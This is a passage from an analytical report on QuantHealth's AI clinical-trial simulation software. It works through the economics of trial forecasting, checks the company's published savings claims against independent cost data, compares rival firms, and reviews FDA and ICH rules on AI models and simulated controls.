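The sponsor could instead run only the trials that a model predicts will succeed. The average gain per trial considered, counting a cancelled trial as zero, is then:

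$$\text{gain} = p\,s\,V - \left[\,p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)\,\right] C$$

As before, *p* is the success rate, and *s* and *c* are the shares of successes and failures that the model identifies. *V* is the value of a success and *C* is the cost of a trial. Models A and B from the earlier discussion of accuracy are both right 88% of the time, but in 1,000 trials A misses 35 successes and B misses 116.

| Policy | Trials run out of 1,000 | Average gain if a success is worth $200 million | Average gain if a success is worth $1 billion |
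|---|---|---|---|
| Run every trial | 1,000 | $17.8 million | $249 million |
| Run those model A favours | 339 | $37.2 million | $240 million |
| Run those model B favours | 177 | $27.5 million | $166 million |

At $200 million per success, both models help. Following model A cancels 661 trials, which saves $26.4 billion and gives up 35 successes worth $7 billion. At $1 billion per success, those 35 successes are worth $35 billion, more than the cancelled trials would have cost, so the sponsor does better to run every trial.

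The sponsor should run a trial whenever its chance of success multiplied by *V* is more than *C*. When model A predicts failure, the trial still has a 5.3% chance of succeeding (35 of 661), so cancelling it is a mistake if a success is worth more than about $755 million. For model B the threshold is about $284 million, because a trial it predicts will fail has a 14% chance of succeeding.

*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2022) estimated the value of drugs from movements in share prices. If investors think a drug has a 90% chance of approval, its approval raises the company's value by only the remaining 10% of what the drug is worth. A $200 million rise would therefore imply a drug worth $2 billion. For smaller listed companies, the average was $2.16 billion, ranging from $1.4 billion for cardiovascular drugs to $7.1 billion for rare-disease drugs.

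Passing Phase 2 is worth less than approval. By the BIO success rates, about 52% of the drugs that pass will reach the market, which reduces $2.16 billion to $1.1 billion. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives average times and costs for the remaining steps. Discounting this $1.1 billion at the paper's rate of 11% a year for three and a half years, and subtracting about $90 million for Phase 3, leaves roughly $700 million.

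By their figures, the average Phase 2 trial costs only about $14 million (235 patients at $58,618 each, in 2018 dollars). At that cost, the limit for model A falls from $755 million to about $260 million. So for an average drug, a sponsor should run the Phase 2 trial even if a model as good as A predicts failure. Such a prediction is more useful for the many drugs worth far less than the average.

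The $40 million in the example is closer to the cost of a Phase 3 trial, although estimates of that cost vary widely. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found published medians from $19 million to $200 million. Ponnam (2026), in *Clinical Trial Per-Patient Cost Analytics For Procurement And Sponsor Strategy*, cites Phase 3 budgets of more than $65 million for oncology trials and more than $54 million for other trials.

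### Improving a trial instead of cancelling it

The more valuable the drug, the more a better protocol is worth. If a redesign raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, it is worth $20 million when a success is worth $200 million, and $100 million when a success is worth $1 billion. This favours QuantHealth's emphasis on design, since large drug makers mostly want help with drugs they expect to sell well. But the value depends on whether the redesign actually produces the 10-point increase, which is harder to check than a prediction of success or failure.

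Even a mediocre model could be worth buying. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of successes and 70% of failures, which is closer to how language models did in independent tests. If each trial costs $40 million and each success is worth $200 million, the model would raise the average gain per trial from $17.8 million to $23.8 million. A sponsor could therefore pay up to $6 million per trial for it without losing money. QuantHealth doesn't appear to publish its prices, so an outsider can't compare them with that figure.

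### The respiratory trial and its $200 million saving

In an August 2024 release, QuantHealth described its work for the respiratory team of an unnamed drug company. The software simulated more than 5,000 versions of a protocol "within minutes", found more than 30 with a positive result and picked the one with the best odds. According to QuantHealth, the chosen protocol shortened the study by 11 months, saving $15 million, and needed 251 fewer patients, saving $200 million, and 1.5 fewer full-time staff, saving $385,000.

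The patient figure can't be right as it stands. It implies a saving of about $797,000 per patient, while Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a patient in a respiratory trial at $43,563 in Phase 2 and $46,764 in Phase 3. Costs have risen since 2018, but not 17-fold. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a Phase 3 respiratory trial with the average 516 patients costs $24 million, so QuantHealth's customer would have saved the cost of eight such trials by removing 251 people from one.

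Two other sources support this. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) divided up drug companies' total research spending, including laboratory work and overheads, and found that each additional month of one patient's participation was associated with $6,475 of spending. At that rate, $797,000 would keep a single patient in a trial for more than ten years. *From Signal to Certainty*, a review of COPD trials, puts the cost of a pivotal trial with more than 1,000 participants at up to $77.2 million.

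The release may have swapped the two amounts. If needing 251 fewer patients saved $15 million, each patient would have cost about $60,000, which is reasonable. Finishing 11 months sooner would then have saved $200 million, or about $597,000 a day, which is close to published estimates of the sales a company loses when a drug is late. Drug Discovery and Development repeated the amounts in the original order.

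Those estimates come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research centre in Boston. For decades the industry had used a figure of about $4 million a day, derived in 1993 from the sales of a typical blockbuster. *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial Really Cost?* (Getz, 2024) replaced it with an average of about $500,000, based on sales of 645 drugs launched since 2000. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025), a white paper from the centre, gives $800,000 for the same number of drugs without explaining the difference. Both put the average direct cost of running a trial at about $40,000 a day, with $23,737 for Phase 2 and $55,716 for Phase 3.

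| Change in the respiratory trial | QuantHealth's figure | From independent averages |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fewer patients | $200 million | $11 million to $12 million |
| 11 months less of running the trial | $15 million | $8 million (Phase 2) to $19 million (Phase 3) |
| 11 months of earlier sales | Not given | $168 million to $268 million, if the drug is approved |

The table also suggests that QuantHealth may instead have labelled the $15 million correctly, because that is a normal cost for running a trial for 11 months. In that case, only the $200 million is wrong or mislabelled. The company could settle the matter by publishing its calculation.

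If the $200 million is earlier sales, it shouldn't appear in a total of "cost reductions". Sales are not profit, and the company receives them only if regulators approve the drug. By Sertkaya and colleagues' rates, a respiratory drug has about a 19% chance of approval when it enters Phase 2 and 68% when it enters Phase 3. The expected value of the earlier sales would be about $37 million for a drug entering Phase 2 or $135 million for one entering Phase 3, but the release doesn't give the phase.

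Adding the first two rows of the table would count some money twice, because Tufts calculates the daily cost by dividing a trial's whole budget, including patient costs, by its length. The $11 million to $12 million for patients is also probably too high. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, explain that the cost per patient is an average that includes monitoring, project management and other costs of the study and its sites. Costs tied directly to patients, such as recruitment and procedures, make up 10% to 70% of the total. If the sponsor kept all its sites open, removing 251 patients might save only $1 million to $8 million.

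A smaller trial can also be more likely to fail. If a success is worth $200 million and removing the patients lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the sponsor loses $10 million on average, which could cancel out the saving. QuantHealth says the likelihood of success "significantly improved", but doesn't say by how much.

### The autoimmune trial and its 2.8-fold improvement

The second case, which QuantHealth published in July 2025, is more believable. One of the ten largest drug companies was planning a Phase 2 trial of a first-in-class autoimmune drug. The simulation identified a group of patients who probably wouldn't respond, and the company redesigned the trial to leave them out. QuantHealth reports that this shortened enrolment by 15 months, saved $31.4 million and raised the predicted probability of success 2.8-fold.

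The savings are large for a Phase 2 trial. In Sertkaya and colleagues' data, the average Phase 2 trial of a drug that acts on the immune system has 323 patients and costs $15.5 million, about half the $31.4 million that this redesign is supposed to have saved. Spread over 15 months, the savings come to about $69,000 a day, nearly three times the Tufts average for Phase 2. However, Tufts found that immunology trials were among the most expensive per day, and this trial may have been unusually big. The savings are possible, but a budget is needed to support the claim.

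The 15-month saving can also be checked against the sample-size formula. Excluding people who can't respond makes the average effect larger, so the trial needs fewer patients, but it also shrinks the recruitment pool. In the earlier example, where 30% of patients couldn't respond, a perfect test also cut the number of people to screen by 30%, from 712 to 500. Enrolment time falls by the same share if candidates arrive at a steady rate. If the original plan allowed 30 months for enrolment, saving 15 would require half of the patients to be non-responders and the software to identify them perfectly. If planned enrolment were longer, a smaller share of non-responders would be enough to save 15 months.

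The financial value of the 2.8-fold rise in the probability of success can't be calculated because QuantHealth didn't give the starting probability. If a success were worth $200 million, a rise from 5% to 14% would be worth $18 million, and a rise from 30% to 84% would be worth $108 million. The model that recommended the change also estimated the probabilities before and after it, so any error in its predictions about the non-responders would make the new design look better than it is.

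### What would show that the savings occurred

Both case studies compare a new protocol with one the sponsor never ran. It is unclear from either one whether the redesigned trial has finished, or even started. To confirm the savings, a sponsor would need the protocol and budget it had approved before seeing the simulation, and the actual enrolment time, cost and result of the redesigned trial.

Even those records wouldn't show what the simulation contributed. Sponsors revise their protocols anyway, and their own statisticians might have removed the same patients. A sponsor could test this by having its team write down its best revised protocol before seeing QuantHealth's recommendation. If the two are nearly the same, the simulation added little, even if the revision saved a lot of money.

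A large drug company could go further and choose at random which of its planned trials to simulate. Differences in enrolment time and cost might become visible after a few dozen trials, but differences in success rates would take much longer to detect. The test would need about 160 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 45%, so several companies would have to pool their results.

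### What sales and customers reveal

QuantHealth says its sales grew eightfold in 2025. It hasn't published the amount for either year, and eightfold growth could mean an increase from $500,000 to $4 million or from $5 million to $40 million. Inbar cited growth in both "bookings and revenue". Bookings are contracts that customers have signed, including for work the company hasn't yet done, so they can rise much faster than revenue. It isn't clear from the release which grew eightfold.

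In August 2024 QuantHealth had five of the 20 largest drug companies as customers and expected to double that within a year. By March 2026 it had twelve. Pennic describes the software as "embedded in clinical development workflows" at all twelve, but QuantHealth's own releases call them partners, which could mean anything from a single pilot to use across a whole division.

QuantHealth also reports that existing clients have made larger commitments and are using its product for more of their drugs. Repeat purchases are better evidence than first ones, because these customers have seen the product and can test it on unpublished trial results. If the predictions had been obviously bad, some would probably have left.

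Few of the customers that renewed in 2025 can have done so because a trial designed with the software had succeeded. The average Phase 2 trial lasts 34 months and the average Phase 3 trial 38 months, according to Sertkaya and colleagues, so a company that first used the software in 2024 would typically wait until 2027 for a result. It is more likely that customers renewed because the simulations were useful in planning meetings, where a clear comparison of protocols can help even if its probabilities are wrong.

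A sponsor with serious doubts could still have good reason to buy. Model A is worth $19.4 million per trial in the $200 million example. If a sponsor thought QuantHealth's software had a 10% chance of being that good and was otherwise useless, a simulation would be worth about $1.9 million to it, provided the sponsor could find out which was true before acting on the prediction. The price is also a minor expense for the largest drug companies. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the top 20 spent an average of $4.7 billion each on research and development in 2019, so a $1 million contract would be about 0.02% of that average.

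Sanofi's position is harder to interpret because its venture arm owns part of QuantHealth. *AI模拟临床试验赛道升温* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that Sanofi is integrating the software into its research and development. The article wrongly places Sanofi's investment before the 2023 funding round, so it is a weak source for how much Sanofi uses the software. Published results from Sanofi's own trials would be much stronger evidence than its continued support.

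### Choosing drugs and forecasting rivals

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the sponsor could afford every worthwhile trial. Companies usually can't, so forecasts are more valuable for choosing among drugs than for judging one drug alone. Suppose a company has 60 candidates and money for ten trials. If it picks at random, about 2.9 will succeed. If it picks from the drugs that model A predicts will succeed, about 7.5 will, and with model B about 9.8 will. With a success worth $1 billion, model B was the worst guide when the company could run every trial. It is the best one here because the few drugs it predicts will succeed almost always do.

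This is a good commercial reason for QuantHealth to move beyond protocols and into decisions about which drugs to develop or license. But the price that an investor or a company buying a drug pays already reflects other people's forecasts, so correctly predicting success earns nothing if the price already assumes it. When several companies bid, the winner is also likely to have overestimated the drug's chances, much as the top-scoring protocol tends to be one that the software overrated.

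In May 2026, QuantHealth launched a competitor-forecasting product that combines its trial model with AI agents and market news. The product predicts the results of rivals' trials, overall and in subgroups of patients, for drugs in development and drugs already on sale. Customers can then see where their own drug might have an advantage and adjust its target population while it is still in early trials. QuantHealth says three of the 20 largest drug companies already use the core features.

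Comparing two forecasts is less reliable than making one, because both can be wrong. Suppose the software predicts that 45% of patients will respond to the customer's drug and 40% to a rival's, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points, and the chance that the customer's drug is better is about 76%. If the standard deviation for the rival's drug is 10 points, the chance falls to 67%. The error for the rival's drug is probably larger, since QuantHealth lacks the early trial data that the rival holds. Errors that affect both drugs equally would cancel out, which helps most when the drugs work in similar ways.

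This product would suit the kind of prospective test described earlier, because the forecasts use no confidential data from the companies running the trials. QuantHealth could keep the forecasts private until each trial has reported, so paying customers would still see them first. It also has to keep each customer's confidential data separate, because with twelve of the top 20 as clients, it will often forecast trials of one client's drug for another client.

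### How the round compares with others

QuantHealth's $45 million was larger than several other recent rounds for companies that use AI in clinical trials.

| Company | Round | Main source of predictions or data |
|---|---|---|
| QuantHealth | $45 million Series B, August 2026 | Patient records and a knowledge graph |
| Orakl Oncology | $34 million Series A, November 2026 | Drug tests on patients' tumour cells |
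| Aevius | $22 million seed, November 2026 | Few details published |
| Qureight | $20 million Series B, July 2026 | Chest scans |

Orakl is the closest to QuantHealth in what it promises. The Paris company, which came out of the Gustave Roussy cancer centre in 2023, grows organoids, small three-dimensional cultures, from patients' tumours. It exposes them to a drug and combines the responses with molecular data and the patients' medical records, according to *Orakl Oncology Raises $34M to Scale Virtual Cancer Patient Cohorts* (Pennic, 2026). For a first-in-class drug, Orakl therefore has direct measurements of the drug acting on human tumour tissue before any patient takes it, which QuantHealth lacks.

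Organoids usually lack a working immune system and blood supply, so they are poorly suited to testing many immunotherapies, and they can't show side effects elsewhere in the body. The approach also doesn't extend easily from cancer to the heart or lung diseases QuantHealth covers.

Orakl also advertises 90% accuracy and says it closely predicted the results of recent pancreatic cancer trials in advance. Pennic's article doesn't give the number of trials or the share that succeeded, so the figure is as hard to interpret as QuantHealth's. Orakl claims a "commercial pipeline" covering 18 of the top 20 drug companies just over a year after its commercial launch. If both companies use the same top 20, at least ten of those drug makers are dealing with both. This overlap is consistent with an industry trying out many tools at once, which is a reason not to read much into a list of famous customers.

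Noetik, the oncology company that Inbar distinguished from QuantHealth, announced a $40 million funding round in 2024. It relies on tumour biology, which can reveal differences between patients that insurance claims don't record, but detailed samples are available for far fewer people than claims are.

Unlearn, which raised $50 million in 2024, is best known for forecasting how each trial participant would do on the control treatment. Sponsors can use those forecasts to run trials with fewer control patients. Forecasting control outcomes is a narrower task than predicting whether a new drug will work, and much easier to check, because almost every trial has control patients whose real outcomes Unlearn can compare with its forecasts.

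The other two companies overlap less with QuantHealth. Dina (2026), in *Qureight raises $20m for a chest AI to speed drug trials*, reports that Cambridge-based Qureight is building a foundation model of the chest for lung and heart trials. Scans measure aspects of disease that claims don't record, so the model could supply some of the endpoints that QuantHealth has to approximate. Aevius raised its money from Insight Partners, and Davis (2026), in *Aevius raises $22M for clinical intelligence platform*, notes that its founders had sold their previous company, Modella AI, to AstraZeneca in January. Drug makers can evidently buy companies with this kind of expertise, so QuantHealth could lose some of its largest customers.

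The size of these rounds is a poor guide to which company's predictions are best. Investors also consider sales growth, market size and the chance of a takeover, and none of the companies has published a prospective test large enough to compare with the others. The sums are also small by the standards of drug development. QuantHealth's entire round wouldn't cover one typical Phase 3 trial at the costs Ponnam cites.

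## When simulated results can be used with regulators

A sponsor can use a simulation in its own planning without anyone's permission. The requirements are stricter when it wants a regulator to rely on the result, and strictest when simulated patients would replace real ones.

| Use | What the sponsor needs | Does QuantHealth sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a design inside the company | Enough confidence in the forecast to act on it | Yes |
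| Supporting a design in talks with a regulator | A documented model, suitable data and tests relevant to that design | Customers could use its results this way, but it doesn't seem to have published an example |
| Replacing some evidence from patients | Strong evidence that the predictions match what would have happened to real patients | Apparently not |

QuantHealth's main products, which compare protocols, help choose drugs and forecast rivals' results, belong in the first row. A bad forecast in these uses can waste money or end a good drug's development, but it can't get an ineffective drug approved, because the drug still has to succeed in real patients. The same protection applies when a sponsor uses a simulation to argue for a trial design, but it is partly lost when simulated results replace patients.

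Sponsors can already discuss simulations with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a trial starts. Since 2018 the agency has run a programme of meetings about models used in drug development, and clinical trial simulation is one of its priorities. In June 2026, FDA officials said that a growing number of submissions use both AI and real-world evidence, according to *DIA*, a RAPS report from an industry conference.

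### The FDA's seven steps, applied to a simulated control group

FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) explains how the agency expects sponsors to justify an AI model. The aim is to establish credibility, meaning trust in the model's performance for one particular purpose.

Suppose a sponsor is planning a Phase 3 trial of an arthritis drug. The sponsor wants to enrol 300 patients on the drug but only 150 on standard treatment, and to add 150 simulated patients to the standard-treatment group.

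Step 1 is to define the question. Here it might be "Does the drug reduce symptoms more than standard treatment after six months?"

In step 2, the sponsor defines the context of use, which is what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. Here, the model predicts six-month symptom scores on standard treatment, and the sponsor pools these predictions with the scores of the 150 real control patients.

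Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which depends on two ratings. Influence is how much the model contributes compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Half of the control group is simulated, so the influence is considerable. The consequence is high because patients could end up taking a drug that is no better than their existing treatment. The FDA would probably rate the overall risk at or near the top of its scale.

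Two FDA examples show how other evidence lowers the risk. In one, an AI model is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can go home without 24-hour monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In the other, a manufacturer uses AI to check how full its drug vials are. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

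The risk would be much lower if the arthritis sponsor used the same software only to choose between a six-month trial and a one-year trial. A wrong answer might lead to a poor trial, but the trial would still test the drug with real patients in both arms.

Step 4 is a plan for showing that the model is credible. The sponsor describes the model's inputs, outputs, structure and training, and explains why it chose that approach. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for all of this and more. QuantHealth has published few of these details, so a customer would need the company to disclose them to the agency.

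The plan also has to show that the data are relevant and reliable. Insurance claims would be hard to justify as relevant in this example, because they contain no arthritis symptom scores. The FDA distinguishes training data, which developers use to build a model, from tuning data, which they use to choose between versions of it. It treats testing as a separate, later stage. By those definitions, a finished trial that developers used to adjust their simulation is tuning data, so a back-test on it wouldn't count as testing.

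The sponsor then carries out the plan (step 5), reports the results and any departures from the plan (step 6), and determines whether the model is adequate for its purpose (step 7). The arthritis sponsor might have planned to predict the average control score to within one point in each of five finished trials. If the predictions were that accurate in only three, the sponsor would have to report the two misses. It could then enrol more real control patients, which would reduce the model's influence and the risk.

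The FDA sets no general minimum accuracy for models, so a figure such as "up to 90%" doesn't determine whether it would accept one. A model could be accurate enough to choose a trial's length but far too inaccurate to replace the trial's control patients.

### The draft's status and limits

In July 2026 the US health department's guidance database still listed FDA's document as a draft, and no final version appears to have been published by December. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. A newer version may also appear under a different name because, according to FDA (2026), an executive order now has federal agencies writing "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

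Even a final version would contain recommendations, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfied the law. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released ten principles for AI in drug development that they had written together. These are also optional. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes them as something companies "can consider".

The draft excludes drug discovery and AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, as long as that AI doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Using QuantHealth's software to decide which drug to license would also fall outside the draft's framework, which covers only information meant to support a regulatory decision.

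Protocols are less clear-cut because a sponsor has to submit one before the trial begins. If the sponsor can defend the entry rules on medical grounds, it may never need to mention the simulation, but if the simulation is the main reason for leaving some patients out, it should expect questions about the model. The FDA encourages sponsors to ask early when they are unsure. If doctors would later need the software to decide who should get the drug, it might count as a medical device, which the draft leaves to other rules.

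### The international guideline on models

M15 is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. It covers model-informed drug development, the use of models that combine data from the laboratory, earlier trials and other sources to help make decisions about a drug. The equations for drug concentration and response described earlier are typical of these models.

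The draft the council released in November 2024 has much in common with the FDA's framework. A sponsor states the question and the context of use, then rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. The sponsor also rates the model's impact, which depends on how far the proposal departs from what regulators normally expect. It is ordinary practice to use a model to choose between two doses that a trial will then test. The impact is much larger if the sponsor uses a model to avoid a trial that regulators would usually require, and the sponsor should then expect closer scrutiny.

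M15 could make it easier to present one simulation to several regulators, because they would all ask for similar documents. It doesn't make the simulation more accurate, and regulators everywhere would raise the same objections to a model with little evidence behind it.

### Using predictions without replacing patients

The best-established regulatory use of patient forecasts is covariate adjustment, which is much more modest than replacing a control group. In September 2022 the EMA issued a favourable opinion on Unlearn's method for this, prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA), in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as symptom scores. In *AI Digital Twins and Synthetic Data* (Bierer and Bertolini, 2025), a webinar that Unlearn helped present, the company says that the FDA concurred.

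The trial still randomises real patients to both arms. Before treatment starts, a model uses each patient's initial data to predict how that patient would do on the control treatment. The analysis then includes this prediction as a covariate, a characteristic that helps explain differences between patients:

$$Y_i = a + b\,T_i + c\,P_i + \text{error}_i$$

*Y* is the patient's actual outcome, *T* is 1 for the new drug and 0 for the control, and *P* is the prediction. The trial's own data determine *a*, *b* and *c*, and *b* is the estimated effect of the drug. Statisticians routinely adjust for age or initial severity in the same way, and PROCOVA combines many such characteristics into one number.

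If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is ρ, the adjustment reduces the unexplained variance by a fraction ρ² and the required number of patients by about the same fraction. A correlation of 0.35 gives a reduction of about 12%, the figure Bierer and Bertolini use for a hypothetical Alzheimer's trial.

| | Standard trial | Same size, with predictions | Smaller control group, with predictions |
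|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug and on the control | 800 and 800 | 800 and 800 | 800 and 633 |
| Power | 80% | 84.6% | 80% |
| Enrolment time | 21 months | 21 months | 19 months |
| Power if the predictions turn out to be useless | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The last row follows from the same formulas. If the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, *c* will be close to zero and the analysis will give almost the same answer as one without them. A sponsor that kept all 1,600 patients loses almost no statistical power, while one that enrolled 167 fewer loses somewhat more, but its estimate of the drug's effect is still unbiased.

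Unlearn also calculates that the smaller trial would cost $501 million instead of $560 million. That assumes the whole budget shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, which overstates the savings because many costs are fixed.

An inaccurate prediction distorts the estimated benefit much more when it replaces the control group. Suppose patients worsen by an average of 5 points on the control treatment and 4 points on the drug, so the drug's true benefit is 1 point. The model, however, predicts that they would worsen by 7 points on the control. If the sponsor compares treated patients with this prediction, the benefit appears to be 3 points. In the randomised trial, the average prediction is about 7 in both arms, so the error cancels out and the estimated benefit is still about 1 point.

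This works only if the model uses only data recorded before treatment begins. A blood test taken a month later, for instance, could reflect the drug's effect, and adjusting for the result could hide part of the benefit.

Regulators sometimes accept a comparison with patients outside the trial. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa, a treatment for a rare and fatal childhood brain disease, after comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from an earlier study. The untreated children were real patients, and the course of the disease is so predictable that a clear difference was hard to attribute to anything but the drug. Simulated controls for a common disease with a variable course would be much harder to justify.

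Unlearn's data also suit this purpose better than insurance claims do. Its Alzheimer's data cover about 15,000 patients from the control arms of 36 trials and 20,000 people from observational studies, and include the cognitive scores that Alzheimer's trials use as endpoints.

### The 2026 US rule on "nonclinical" tests

The FDA's new rule leaves the standards of evidence unchanged, as *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts* notes (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). The article is more careful than its headline, which was the most sweeping among reports in autumn 2026 that suggested the FDA had begun to allow simulated evidence.

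On 21 September 2026, the FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its drug regulations (FDA, 2026). The rule is meant to clarify that developers can use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before anyone takes it. It does not ban animal studies or change evidentiary standards.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the definition of a nonclinical test includes work done by computer (in silico). Congress had already written that into law in 2022, so the FDA's rule mainly brings its regulations into line with that law.

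The rule wasn't yet in force in early December 2026, although Nexithon Technologies wrote as if it were. The FDA issued it as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial. *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026), by Rise for Animals, a group that campaigns against animal testing, gives 7 December as the deadline for comments and 4 February 2027 as the earliest date the rule could take effect. If significant objections arrive, the FDA will withdraw the rule and start the ordinary process.

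Congress may require the change anyway. A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the government a year to make it. The Senate has passed its own version, but by late September the two chambers had not agreed on a common text.

The computer models the FDA has in mind are also quite different from QuantHealth's main product. In 2025, when the FDA announced its plan to reduce animal testing, it gave the example of software that simulates how an antibody spreads through the body and predicts its side effects. A QuantHealth forecast of an untested drug's side effects might count as an in silico test under the definition, but the sponsor would still have to convince the FDA that the forecast was reliable.

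Getting regulators to accept simulated results could be difficult even if the results are good. Emulate's liver chip, a device that uses human cells to detect drugs that damage the liver, had 87% sensitivity and 100% specificity in a study of 27 drugs. Its FDA qualification was still pending in October 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. In March 2026 the FDA released draft guidance on validating non-animal methods, which should at least make its expectations clearer.

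US law requires evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled investigations that include studies in people. Changing the wording for nonclinical tests doesn't affect that requirement, so the rule doesn't let a sponsor use simulated patients to prove that a drug works.

A separate FDA guideline from 2023 does deal with simulations as evidence, but it covers medical devices and models based on physics or biological mechanisms, and it excludes standalone machine learning. It wouldn't apply to QuantHealth's software, which uses machine learning to simulate drug trials.

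### Inbar's hope for new routes

Inbar told Buntz in April 2026 that "we're potentially opening up totally new regulatory pathways". He didn't describe one, and under current US rules a sponsor can't win approval with simulated patients in place of a trial. Sponsors can already use QuantHealth's results to support a trial design in ordinary meetings with the FDA.

QuantHealth would probably have the best chance of formal acceptance by following Unlearn and offering its control-arm forecasts as covariates. It wouldn't have to prove that it can predict a first-in-class drug's effect, and a poor forecast wouldn't bias the trial. But this would be a much smaller achievement than the one QuantHealth advertises, and it could take years. Unlearn was founded in 2017 and received the European opinion five years later, and its method still needs a randomised control group.
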